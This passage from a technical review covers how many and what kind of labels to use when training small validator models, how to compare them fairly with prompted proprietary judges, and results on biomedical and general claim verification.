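Noise also lowered Laya's confidence relative to its accuracy. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 24.3 points below with 40% random errors. This underconfidence is expected in a model that learns to predict noisy labels.

These exchange rates are rough. Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once, and two runs on 564 clean rows differed by more than two points. The 10% noise result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Single runs can be very misleading. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2 scored 52.2 on a reading test with 30% of its training answers wrong and 73.9 with 40% wrong. The generator that wrote Laya's training data also wrote all of its test messages, and no person labelled any of them, so real messages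 would probably require more training rows.

### Learning curves with human labels

In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) used one person's labels for 722 emails. He set aside 135 emails for testing and fine-tuned models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters on up to 587. The labels included three kinds of yes-or-no judgement, like a validator's, such as whether an email needed a reply. The models' average accuracy on these three was as follows:

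| Training labels | Word-count baseline | 0.8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 75.6% | 65.7% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 76.9% | – |
| 100 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| 200 | 88.9% | 87.4% | – |
| 400 | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| 587 | 93.1% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

The baseline was ahead every time, and all three curves were still rising. On a harder task, sorting emails by type, the 0.8-billion model reached 78.5% with 400 labels and fell to 74.1% with 587. The drop was six emails, so it may be due to chance. With all the labels, the 4-billion model recognised the less common types better than the baseline did (macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.41). The training set contained only seven offers and eight spam messages, and the baseline never predicted either type. Lucca suggests collecting at least 15 examples of every class before trying again. For a validator, the number of invalid examples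 may therefore matter more than the total number of examples.

Other studies put the useful minimum at a few hundred labels. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) trained an encoder on 50 to 1,000 labels for four classification tasks and found that it performed below its potential with fewer than 200. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labels small encoders needed to match the best general model prompted without examples. They trained each encoder 100 times with each number of labels to see how much the results varied.

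| Task | Labels to match on average | Labels to match despite variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four topic and intent tasks | 30–40 | 40–60 |
| Sentiment | 350 | 900 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 350 | 500 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 350 | 700 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4,250 | 6,000 |

The last task is closest to checking a claim against a document, and it took over a hundred times as many labels as sorting by topic. The general models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so matching a current one would probably take more labels.

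Models seem to learn even more slowly from labels that express a preference. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two responses, using labels from 17 public datasets. Fine-tuning on 256 labels from each dataset, or 4,352 in total, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement with the labels from 63.8% to 65.7%. Fine-tuning on all the training data, about three quarters of 50,013 pairs, raised it to 72.9%. A 9-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the 4,352 labels but rose from 66.7% to 73.5% with the full set.

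They got more from the small set by leaving the model unchanged. They prompted it to compare the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and used the labels only to learn how much each quality should count. With 256 labels per dataset, this raised agreement to 67.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.8% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning was better for both models when all the labels were used. The method is also slow, because it requires 87 judgements per pair, each repeated with the responses in the opposite order.

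A developer can also start from a model already trained to judge. Xu and colleagues trained their 20-billion-parameter judge, which is larger than a small validator, on 15,000 more pairs of programs. Its score for judging the quality of software tests rose by 10.5 points.

### A budget for repeated labels

Suppose each labeller gets 20% of exam questions wrong, at random. If three of them label the same question and the majority decides, the result is wrong when two or three of them err:

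3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Voting halves the error rate but triples the number of labels needed. By the squared-signal rule, a single label is worth (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 of a perfect one, and the majority label is worth (1 − 0.208)² = 0.63. One question with three labels is therefore worth 1.74 questions with one label each.

If questions are free, 3,000 labels can cover 3,000 questions, worth 1,080 perfect labels, or 1,000 questions three times each, worth 627. If obtaining a question costs as much as two labels, the same budget covers 1,000 questions once, worth 360, or 600 questions three times, worth 376. The two plans break even when an item costs c labels, where

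0.36 / (c + 1) = 0.63 / (c + 3)

This gives c ≈ 1.7. The same calculation for other error rates gives the following results.

| Error rate of one label | Error rate of a majority of three | Value of a triple-labelled item, in single-labelled items | Three labels win if an item costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.2 | 9.0 labels |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 | 1.7 labels |
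| 30% | 21.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 2.2 | 0.7 labels |

Labelling each item once is the better plan when new items cost almost nothing, as with machine-written exam questions. Three labels per item may be worth paying for when each item is a patient record that needs permission to use or the result of a long experiment.

Tests with real annotators mostly give the same result. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used 12,000 labels for each of four language tasks. They trained models of three sizes on 12,000 items labelled once and, separately, on 4,000 items labelled three times. Every model scored higher on every task with the single labels, by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average. Perfect labels for all 12,000 items would have added only another 0.5 to 1.5 points.

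*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves a similar result for yes-or-no labels. Its method does best with one label per item if new items are free, labellers are at least 82.5% accurate and there is enough data. The method trains a model on all the labels, estimates each labeller's reliability from how often they agree with the model, then trains again with more weight on labels from reliable people. In the paper's image experiments, one label per item was best even when labellers were much less accurate than 82.5%.

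Collecting several labels per item can help when there is no independent way to judge the labellers. In one simulation, only a fifth of the labellers were reliable and the rest answered at random. A standard method that estimates reliability only from agreement between labellers did better with five labels per item than with one. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to learn labellers' reliability while fine-tuning a language model, so that unreliable labels get little weight before the model can memorise them. Both methods need a record of who supplied each label.

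### When repeated labels repeat the mistake

The budget calculation assumes that labellers make independent errors. Neither voting nor labelling more questions corrects an error that labellers share. If three people misread the criterion the same way, their majority is as wrong as any one of them. Voting can even make things worse. If each labeller overlooks a missing diagram 60% of the time, a majority of three will overlook it 65% of the time.

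*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking the same expert again as equivalent to asking several experts, on the grounds that expert errors are rare and independent. This may be reasonable for a specialist's occasional slips, but a language model with a fixed prompt tends to repeat its mistakes, so running it three times can make the labels look reliable without correcting the mistakes.

To correct systematic errors, a developer needs a labeller with better information or a clearer criterion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) measured how much this can matter for reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The team started with a model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks, had people check more training pairs in three different ways, and trained on each result.

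| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good response needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also detailed rules, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on comparable sets of pairs, so the difference probably comes from the quality of their checks. The careful checks must have taken longer, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much, so the results don't show which method was the best value for money. Still, adding more pairs helped little on its own. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, and having language models check pairs without human guidance added only 0.1 points. A few careful human labels can make the language models' labels better. When the prompt included similar pairs that people had checked, the models' labels improved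 the score by a further 0.9 points.

### Checking only the suspect labels

A developer can label some items more carefully than others. Chen, Yu and Bowman also labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model on them, and picked the 1,000 items whose labels the model fit worst. They used the remaining 2,000 labels on those items. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels picked this way were wrong.

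This plan beat 12,000 single labels on all four tasks, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average. Each gain was smaller than the typical variation between runs on that task. Rechecking 1,000 items at random did worse than not rechecking. In a later test on sentiment, labelling 8,000 items and rechecking 2,000 worked best. Like confident learning, the method will miss an error that the labeller makes consistently.

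*ActiveLab* (2023) chooses at each round between labelling a new item and rechecking an old one. In a simulation with far more unlabelled items than the budget could cover, the option to recheck helped more when the annotators were less accurate. Some rechecking may therefore be worthwhile when labels are very noisy, even if unlabelled items are free, provided the developer picks the right items to recheck.

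Choosing which labels to check is especially valuable when invalid items are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 exam questions are invalid, and a labeller gets 10% of each kind wrong. The labeller marks 164 questions invalid, but 92 of them are valid, so 56% of the "invalid" labels are wrong, compared with 1% of the "valid" labels. A second, independent labeller with the same accuracy could check just those 164 questions and would confirm about 74 as invalid, of which about 65 would be correct. The share of wrong "invalid" labels would fall from 56% to 12% with 16% more labels.

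When a language model supplies the labels, its error rate is a starting point for deciding how many a person should check. If 90% of the labels are accurate, a person needs to check at least 10%. *ACT as Human* (2025) has a model criticise its own labels and sends the most doubtful ones to people. Because the critic misses some errors, the paper recommends checking more than the minimum. A 10% buffer nearly removed the remaining loss in accuracy on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two.

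### A procedure for choosing

1. **Label a pilot set.** A reasonable size is 800 items from the real generator, with 400 for training and 400 for testing. At an accuracy of about 85%, 400 test items give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Lucca's 135 gave an interval about 15 points wide. If invalid items are rare, the pilot has to be larger or include extra ones.

2. **Have a second labeller judge every item independently.** This should be another person, or a model from a different family, who does not see the first label. If both have the same error rate p and their errors are independent, they will disagree on a share d = 2p(1 − p) of yes-or-no items. A disagreement of 18% then implies that each is wrong 10% of the time, and 32% implies 20%. Shared errors don't show up as disagreements, so an expert should settle the disputed items and also check a random sample of those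 on which the labellers agree. For the test set, it is worth having the expert check everything.

3. **Sort the errors by cause.** Khan and Misri's second model disagreed with the original label on 33 multiple-choice items. In 16 of those, it chose the option that Laya was most likely to confuse with the original, compared with about nine expected by chance. A cluster like this suggests that the criterion is unclear or that one labeller has a blind spot.

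4. **Draw a learning curve.** The developer trains on 100, 200 and 400 labels, with at least three random seeds at each size, and trains a word-count baseline on the same items. A further set of runs uses the 400 labels after the expert's corrections. All of them are scored on the checked test set.

5. **Choose what to buy next.** If most errors are scattered and the last doubling of labels raised accuracy by more than the spread between seeds, the developer should label new items once each. If the corrections helped more than the doubling did, the money should go to checking doubtful labels, starting with the rarer class. If the errors cluster, the developer should rewrite the criterion or change the labeller before buying any more labels. And if neither more labels nor better ones made a difference, the next thing to try is a different base model.

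## What makes a comparison with a proprietary model fair?

A fair comparison gives both models the same information about the task and scores them on labels that favour neither. It also uses test items that neither model has seen, and enough of them to tell a real gap from chance. Unequal information is easy to overlook. A validator trained on 1,000 labels has learned how its labellers decided unclear cases, while a proprietary model with a one-line prompt has to guess how they decided them.

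### What the proprietary model needs to know

Suppose the lecturers who label exam questions agree to reject any question that mentions a figure, even if a student could answer it without the figure. A validator trained on their labels will learn this rule. A judge prompted only to reject invalid questions will be marked wrong each time the rule matters, although one more sentence in the prompt would have given it the rule.

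In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models from 24 published papers with Jev, a proprietary model that returns a probability for every allowed answer. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no training examples, and it did worse than the original models on 34 of 46 test sets. The researchers attributed 18 of these losses mainly to conventions that the label names don't reveal. In one dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" included posts that promote hate groups. The labellers used this label for 150 test posts, while Jev applied the label literally and used it for 85. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count of 18 is approximate.

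The comparison should therefore include stronger baselines than a judge with a one-line prompt. In order, these are a judge with the labellers' full guidelines, one that also sees labelled examples, one with an automatically optimised prompt, one with a reasoning budget, and the proprietary model after fine-tuning, if its vendor permits that.

Guidelines can greatly affect the results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which three people and 13 language models classified the same texts before and after researchers clarified the instructions. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the people. Two 7-billion-parameter models did worse with the longer instructions, so a small model may need training to apply rules that a large one can follow from a prompt.

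The guidelines have to come from the people who set the standard. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most, without human labels. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other (alpha rose by 0.069), but not detectably more with human experts.

Labelled examples can convey conventions that nobody wrote down. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) added to each prompt the texts from a labelled pool that were most similar to the new item. This raised Jev's accuracy by 6 to 11 points when the pool had equal numbers of each class, but by less than 3 points with more realistic pools. One other model lost 14.5 points. Politeness, capital letters and assigned personas changed Jev's accuracy by less than 2 points. A developer can use the validator's training set as the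 pool, which gives the proprietary model and the validator the same labels.

Automatic optimisation uses those labels to improve the prompt. In Šuppa and Kopčan's version, a language model proposes new questions to ask about each item, and a simple statistical model learns how to combine the answers. They tested this on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short, and measured how much of the gap between Jev and each paper's fully trained method it closed.

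| Method | Labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, with its probabilities adjusted | 400 | 23% |
| Jev, with optimised questions as well | 500 plus a validation set | 72% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 plus a validation set | 59% |
| Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA | 500 plus a validation set | 97% |

The difference between the optimised questions and the encoder is probably not meaningful, because their average scores were within two points once one unstable task was excluded. But the table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An encoder that easily beats Jev when Jev is given a plain prompt may only tie with it once both have used the same 500 labels.

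*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) acknowledges that its proprietary models would probably have done better with examples and careful prompts, but argues that weeks of such work would remove the convenience of buying a model. That objection was reasonable when people optimised prompts by hand, but Šuppa and Kopčan's automated prompt search took 11 minutes and cost $1.66 for a typical task, not counting the work of developing the search.

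Letting a proprietary model reason before it answers doesn't always help. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested four proprietary models on patent classification with a plain prompt, with five examples, and with an instruction to reason briefly first. The models usually scored lower with the reasoning instruction than with the plain prompt. An answer counted as wrong if the researchers' software couldn't read it, so formatting may explain part of the drop. The developer should try several settings on the development set and use the best one in the final test.

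The strongest baseline is the proprietary model fine-tuned on the validator's own training labels. The 97% in the table suggests how strong it might be, since a larger model gained more from the same labels than the encoder did. If a small validator beats the prompted model but loses to the fine-tuned one, its advantage over the prompted model came from training, which a buyer could also get from the vendor.

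The result can also depend on which proprietary model the developer picks. In Huynh and Pham (2026), *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.812, ahead of one proprietary model (0.806) and behind another (0.846).

The validator and the proprietary judge should also get similar tuning effort. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, note that studies of judges often change the model, the prompt and the output format at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Their search covered 4,480 combinations. If a developer tries ten training runs for the validator but only one prompt for the judge, the result partly reflects the difference in effort.

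### The untrained base model as a control

Testing the small model with only a prompt, before fine-tuning, shows how much training added. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) includes this control for a model that decides whether a user's question is ambiguous. Granite-4.1-3B, an open model, scored 64.8% with a prompt and 96.6% after fine-tuning, while GPT-4o scored 79.4% with a prompt. Granite started well behind GPT-4o, so its lead came from training.

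It helps to report the control on more than one measure. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama to score essays raised its F1 from 0.222 to 0.353 but its accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.9%.

The control cannot show whether the model learned to judge better or just learned the labellers' conventions. Giving the base model the full guidelines and some examples helps distinguish the two. Another control is to train only a classification layer and leave the language model unchanged. This alone worked well in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

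### When the test labels are wrong

Developers often take training and test labels from the same labellers, so the validator may learn the labellers' mistakes and score points for repeating them on the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions are labelled wrongly. A prompted judge is right about 95% of the questions, and its errors are unrelated to the labellers'. A validator is right about only 92%, but it copies half of the labellers' mistakes. The test would score the validator higher, even though the judge is more accurate.

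| | Judge | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 900 questions with right labels | 855 | 870 |
| Correct verdicts on the 100 questions with wrong labels | 95 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Verdicts that match the label | 855 + 5 = 860 | 870 + 50 = 920 |
| Score on the test | 86% | 92% |

The judge is three points better than the validator but appears six points worse on this test. Even a perfect judge would score only 90%, which is below the validator's score.

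In a similar case, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*) had a group of language models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets about whether a text agrees with its source. Two of the researchers checked every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels in each dataset were wrong. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while that of a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine models by how well they separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, DeBERTa dropped from second place to eighth. A version trained earlier on a closely related task lost much less and came second.

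This probably overstates the language models' improvement. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the items on which the group of models, which included GPT-4, disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards the group's answer. Mistakes that the models shared with the original labellers stayed in the test.

A fairer check covers every item on which the validator and the judge disagree. Where they agree, a wrong label raises or lowers both scores equally. In the invented example, if the two models' errors are also unrelated apart from the copied mistakes, the models disagree on about 122 questions. An expert who checked only those would find the judge right on 76 and the validator right on 46, which gives the true gap of three points. The expert shouldn't know which model gave which verdict.

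### Scoring judges against several people

When several people rate each item, researchers often combine their ratings into one label, such as the median. This can make a judge look better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which nine students rated how readable pieces of code were. The judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, while the students had an alpha of only 0.23 with each other. But a median of nine ratings is less noisy than any single rating, so it is easier to agree with. When the paper compared each student with the median of the other eight, alpha was 0.40, higher than the judge's, although 124 pieces of code were too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

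Looking only at disputed items can also make a model seem better than people, because human raters naturally show low agreement on items selected for their disagreement. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43 on code summaries whose raters all disagreed. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed, that rater led by 0.39 to 0.48.

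Across all items, the best judges from the original studies did worse than the human baseline on all three benchmarks that He and colleagues examined. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave no consistent improvement. A claim that a validator or a proprietary model has reached human level therefore needs a comparison with a person whose ratings are not part of the label.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) avoids the pooled label by comparing each judge with one annotator at a time. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better. A judge that is consistently too harsh still puts the answers in the right order,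 so a high correlation can hide this fault, which in a validator would mean rejecting valid exam questions.

Salinas and colleagues also found that item-by-item agreement distinguishes judges better than comparing rankings does. They used open Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters as judges, with 6,500 judgements each. The judges agreed with people 48% and 50% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.6 percentage points. When they instead measured how well each judge ranked 26 models, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.88, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference between the judges was smaller than the uncertainties.

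### How large does the test have to be?

If a model scores p on n independent items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A validator that scores 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so its true score probably lies between about 87% and 93%. Many reported gaps between models are smaller than that range.

Testing both models on the same items gives a more precise comparison. McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions.

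| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validator right | 870 | 50 |
| Validator wrong | 30 | 50 |

The validator scores 92% and the judge 90%. If the models were equally good, the 80 questions that only one of them got right should split about evenly. McNemar's statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so the gap is statistically significant. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give the gap a standard error of 1.3 points, and a two-point gap would not be significant.

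To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g, the test needs roughly

n = 7.84 × d / g²

items, where d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right. For a two-point gap, that means about 980 items if d is 5%, 1,570 if it is 8% as in the example, and 3,200 if it is 16%, which is what two models with about 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would produce. The 400 test items suggested earlier for a pilot are enough to choose what to label next, but not to settle a close contest. Bodner estimated that tests of 100 to 200 items correctly rank two nearly equal options only 56% to 64% of the time.

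McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. Five questions written from the same paragraph are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the paragraph may get all five wrong. When Bodner applied an analysis that ignores such grouping to data with no real average difference, it reported a difference 38% to 46% of the time. A common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related items at random and recalculates the gap between the models.

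The models' answers also vary from run to run. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same 6,324 requests twice, 173 labels changed. Testing both models a few times, and retraining the small one with a new random seed each time, shows whether the gap between their scores is larger than this variation. Vendors can change their models, so it also helps to save the proprietary model's answers, its version and the date.

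### One label per test item, or several?

Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Don't Label Twice* that, to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is better, one should label more items once each rather than fewer items several times. If each label is right with probability q and the better classifier leads by ε in true accuracy, its expected lead on the test is (2q − 1)ε. With labels that are 80% accurate, a true gap of two percentage points shrinks to an expected 1.2.

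A majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, as calculated earlier, so the expected gap grows from 1.2 to 1.58 points, a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items leaves the gap at 1.2 points but reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, about 1.73, so the larger test is more likely to identify the better classifier. A majority of three multiplies the gap by at most 1.5, so the larger test has the advantage whatever the accuracy of the labels. Dorner and Hardt prove the general result for large budgets, and their computer check of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

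They recommend several labels per item for measuring a classifier's accuracy precisely, and say that the rule may not hold if unlabelled items are expensive. It can also fail if the worse classifier has learned the label errors, which is a serious problem when comparing a validator with a prompted judge. In the earlier example, the labels are right on about 95% of the questions that only the validator gets right, but on 38% of those that only the judge gets right. As in training, collecting more labels from the same people or taking a majority vote would not correct the errors those people share.

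Single labels therefore work well for comparing two prompted judges, or two validators trained on labels from people who did not label the test set. For a comparison between a validator and a proprietary model, the test labels should come from people whose mistakes the validator has not learned, or an expert should settle the disagreements.

### Test items that a model has already seen

A validator gains an unfair advantage if test items also appear in its training data. Splitting the data by source prevents much of this, but the same text can appear in more than one source. Exact copies are easy to remove, as Huynh and Pham did with 58 social media posts. To find near copies, Bodner measured word overlap and removed test items that closely matched a text in the pool of examples.

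A validator can also learn a shortcut that works only because the training and test data came from the same source. Huynh and Pham used posts labelled according to the forum they appeared in, and 69% of those from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. Deleting the names of conditions from every post lowered the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model's score by 25.4 points and the best proprietary model's by 8.6. A test on posts from elsewhere, by people who had not named their condition, might have given a very different result. A test of a validator for exam questions would ideally include some from a new course or a different generator.

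The proprietary model may have an advantage if it saw public test items during training, and outsiders usually can't check because vendors keep their training data private. As Nahum and colleagues note, a model that had memorised the labels would tend to repeat their errors, so its score on the uncorrected labels would be too high. Open models can have the same problem, and their developers often don't publish their training data either. Removing test items from the fine-tuning set doesn't help if the base model has already seen them.

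Private test items avoid most of this problem. Bodner retested eight of his prompting techniques on four newly written private datasets, and a planned check suggested that public data had distorted the results for two of the techniques. None of the clear effects changed direction on average, so public tests were still useful for finding out which techniques help. When two models are only two or three points apart, a developer should compare them on new questions from the real generator, based on lecture notes that have never been online.

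## Do fine-tuned open models win at checking claims and answers?

Fine-tuned open models sometimes win when the input contains everything needed for the verdict and the test items resemble the training items. However, most of the clear wins are over proprietary models from 2024 or models that answered with little or no reasoning. Proprietary models that reason first are well ahead when the judge has to solve a problem to check an answer.

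### A contest on biomedical claims

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model read a claim and some evidence from medical research, then decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The two datasets were SciFact, where experts wrote the claims, and HealthVer, where the claims come from real health queries. Each supplied 1,008 training examples. The proprietary models got a short prompt that gave no examples, didn't define the three verdicts and didn't ask them to think before answering. Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

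The table compares them with Mistral-7B, the best of the fine-tuned models.

| Test set | Model | Macro-F1 | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 88.4 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| SciFact | GPT-5 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 |
| HealthVer | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 65.2 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
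| HealthVer | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 39.7 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| HealthVer | GPT-5 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 |

On SciFact, all three fine-tuned models scored higher than both proprietary ones, but Mistral's lead over GPT-4o was small. Mistral was right on 48 items that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o was right on 40 that Mistral got wrong. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.46 on McNemar's test).

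Mistral's perfect score on the last class came from a shortcut. Every SciFact example with insufficient evidence had an empty evidence field, and no other example did, so the empty field alone was enough to identify them. GPT-4o sometimes answered these items from general knowledge. For instance, it marked the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol as refuted, although it had been given no evidence. One more sentence in the prompt would probably have prevented this.

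GPT-4o averages about 87 on the other two classes, ahead of Mistral at about 83 and GPT-5 at 82. This average probably understates GPT-4o's lead over Mistral, because whenever GPT-4o called a claim with an empty field "supported" or "refuted", the mistake also lowered its precision on those two classes.

HealthVer has no such shortcut, because its inconclusive examples do contain evidence. Mistral beat GPT-4o by 12 points there and GPT-5 by 23. Kumar reports no significance test for this dataset, but Mistral got about 182 more of the 1,823 test items right than GPT-4o, which is far too many to be chance if the items are independent.

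GPT-4o's low F1 on supported claims accounts for about 10.5 points of Mistral's 12-point lead, and GPT-5 recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims. Both models seem to have required stronger evidence than HealthVer's labellers did before calling a claim supported. Mistral learned the labellers' threshold through fine-tuning. GPT-4o might have learned much of it from full guidelines or a few labelled examples, so the HealthVer results are convincing evidence of a win only over proprietary models given a short prompt.

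The tuning effort was also uneven. Kumar tried nine combinations of training settings for Mistral but only one prompt. Across those nine combinations, validation scores on SciFact ranged from 74.5 to 88.4.

More labels might have widened the lead considerably. BioLinkBERT, an encoder for biomedical text, scored 62.4 on HealthVer after training on the 1,008 examples and 81.9 after training on all 10,590.

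Kumar also tested each model on the dataset it had not been trained on. The proprietary models were not trained on either dataset, so their scores are the same as before.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Qwen2.5-3B | BioLinkBERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | HealthVer | 44.4 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 31.5 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| HealthVer | SciFact | 69.3 | 59.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 85.6 | 77.9 |

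GPT-4o beat every fine-tuned model, whether the model was trained on SciFact and tested on HealthVer or the reverse. The models trained on SciFact had learned to use an empty field as the sign of insufficient evidence, but HealthVer has no empty fields. BioLinkBERT recognised only one of the 727 HealthVer examples with insufficient evidence.

Training on HealthVer worked better, and Kumar calls the resulting transfer robust. That is true compared with the collapse in the other direction, but Mistral was still 16 points behind GPT-4o, and 32 points behind on refuted claims (55.7 to 87.7). Both datasets contain biomedical claims with evidence from research, so the distribution shift was fairly mild. A developer who trains on one source of claims shouldn't expect an advantage over a proprietary model to carry over to another source.

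### General fact-checkers

A model trained on many kinds of claims might transfer better. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) traces this approach to MiniCheck, a small fact-checker from 2024 that matched GPT-4 after training on synthetic data. The best original version had 770 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote its training examples, which included realistic factual errors.

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with MiniCheck, is still in use. It now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a human label for whether a given document supports the claim. A model's overall score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets. When the benchmark's leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, appeared, the best model was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck. It scored 77.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.2, and GPT-4o 75.9. All three models date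 from 2024, and the 0.2-point gap between the top two is too small to mean anything.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) reached 78.1 with a Gemma 3 model of only 1 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation and a verdict for each of the 30,400 examples in the benchmark's development set. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label and used them to train Gemma to write a short explanation before its verdict.

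Gemma had an advantage in this comparison because its training examples came from the same datasets as the test, while the proprietary models had only a prompt. Rao and colleagues took the proprietary models' scores from earlier work. On SciFact, which the benchmark doesn't include, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 64.7, still much better than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 50.0, which is chance level.

The explanations appear to have made a large difference. A version that Rao and colleagues trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5 on the benchmark and 21.7 on SciFact. But the SciFact score is a balanced accuracy so far below 50 that it suggests a problem other than poor judgement, such as answers the scoring software couldn't read, so the explanations may have helped less than these scores imply.

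Training a checker for one field has had mixed results. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that a version of MiniCheck-7B, further trained on synthetic financial claims, beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the project's own data and fell just short of GPT-4o. On a separate set of financial claims, its F1 rose from 53 to 61, but its recall was only 47%. Training may help more when the checker must also name the type of error, since *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggles with fine-grained types.

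The newest comparison on LLM-AggreFact dates from November 2026. Decision models, which answer yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no text, now top the leaderboard. Jev, the proprietary model from the previous section, is one of them. Decision models are general tools, not single-task validators, but they are the strongest available test of whether a modest-sized model can check claims. Hobbs and Hinson compared them with a checker their company sells, which combines three proprietary models. They also tested one of those three alone, an unnamed general-purpose frontier model, on a sample of 2,992 claims.

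| System | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, one prompt | not disclosed | 79.6 (sample) |
| Combined checker | – | 79.5 |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27B | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27B | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27B | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13 | not disclosed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | not disclosed | 78.5 |
| Nimble-v4 | 9B | 77.8 |

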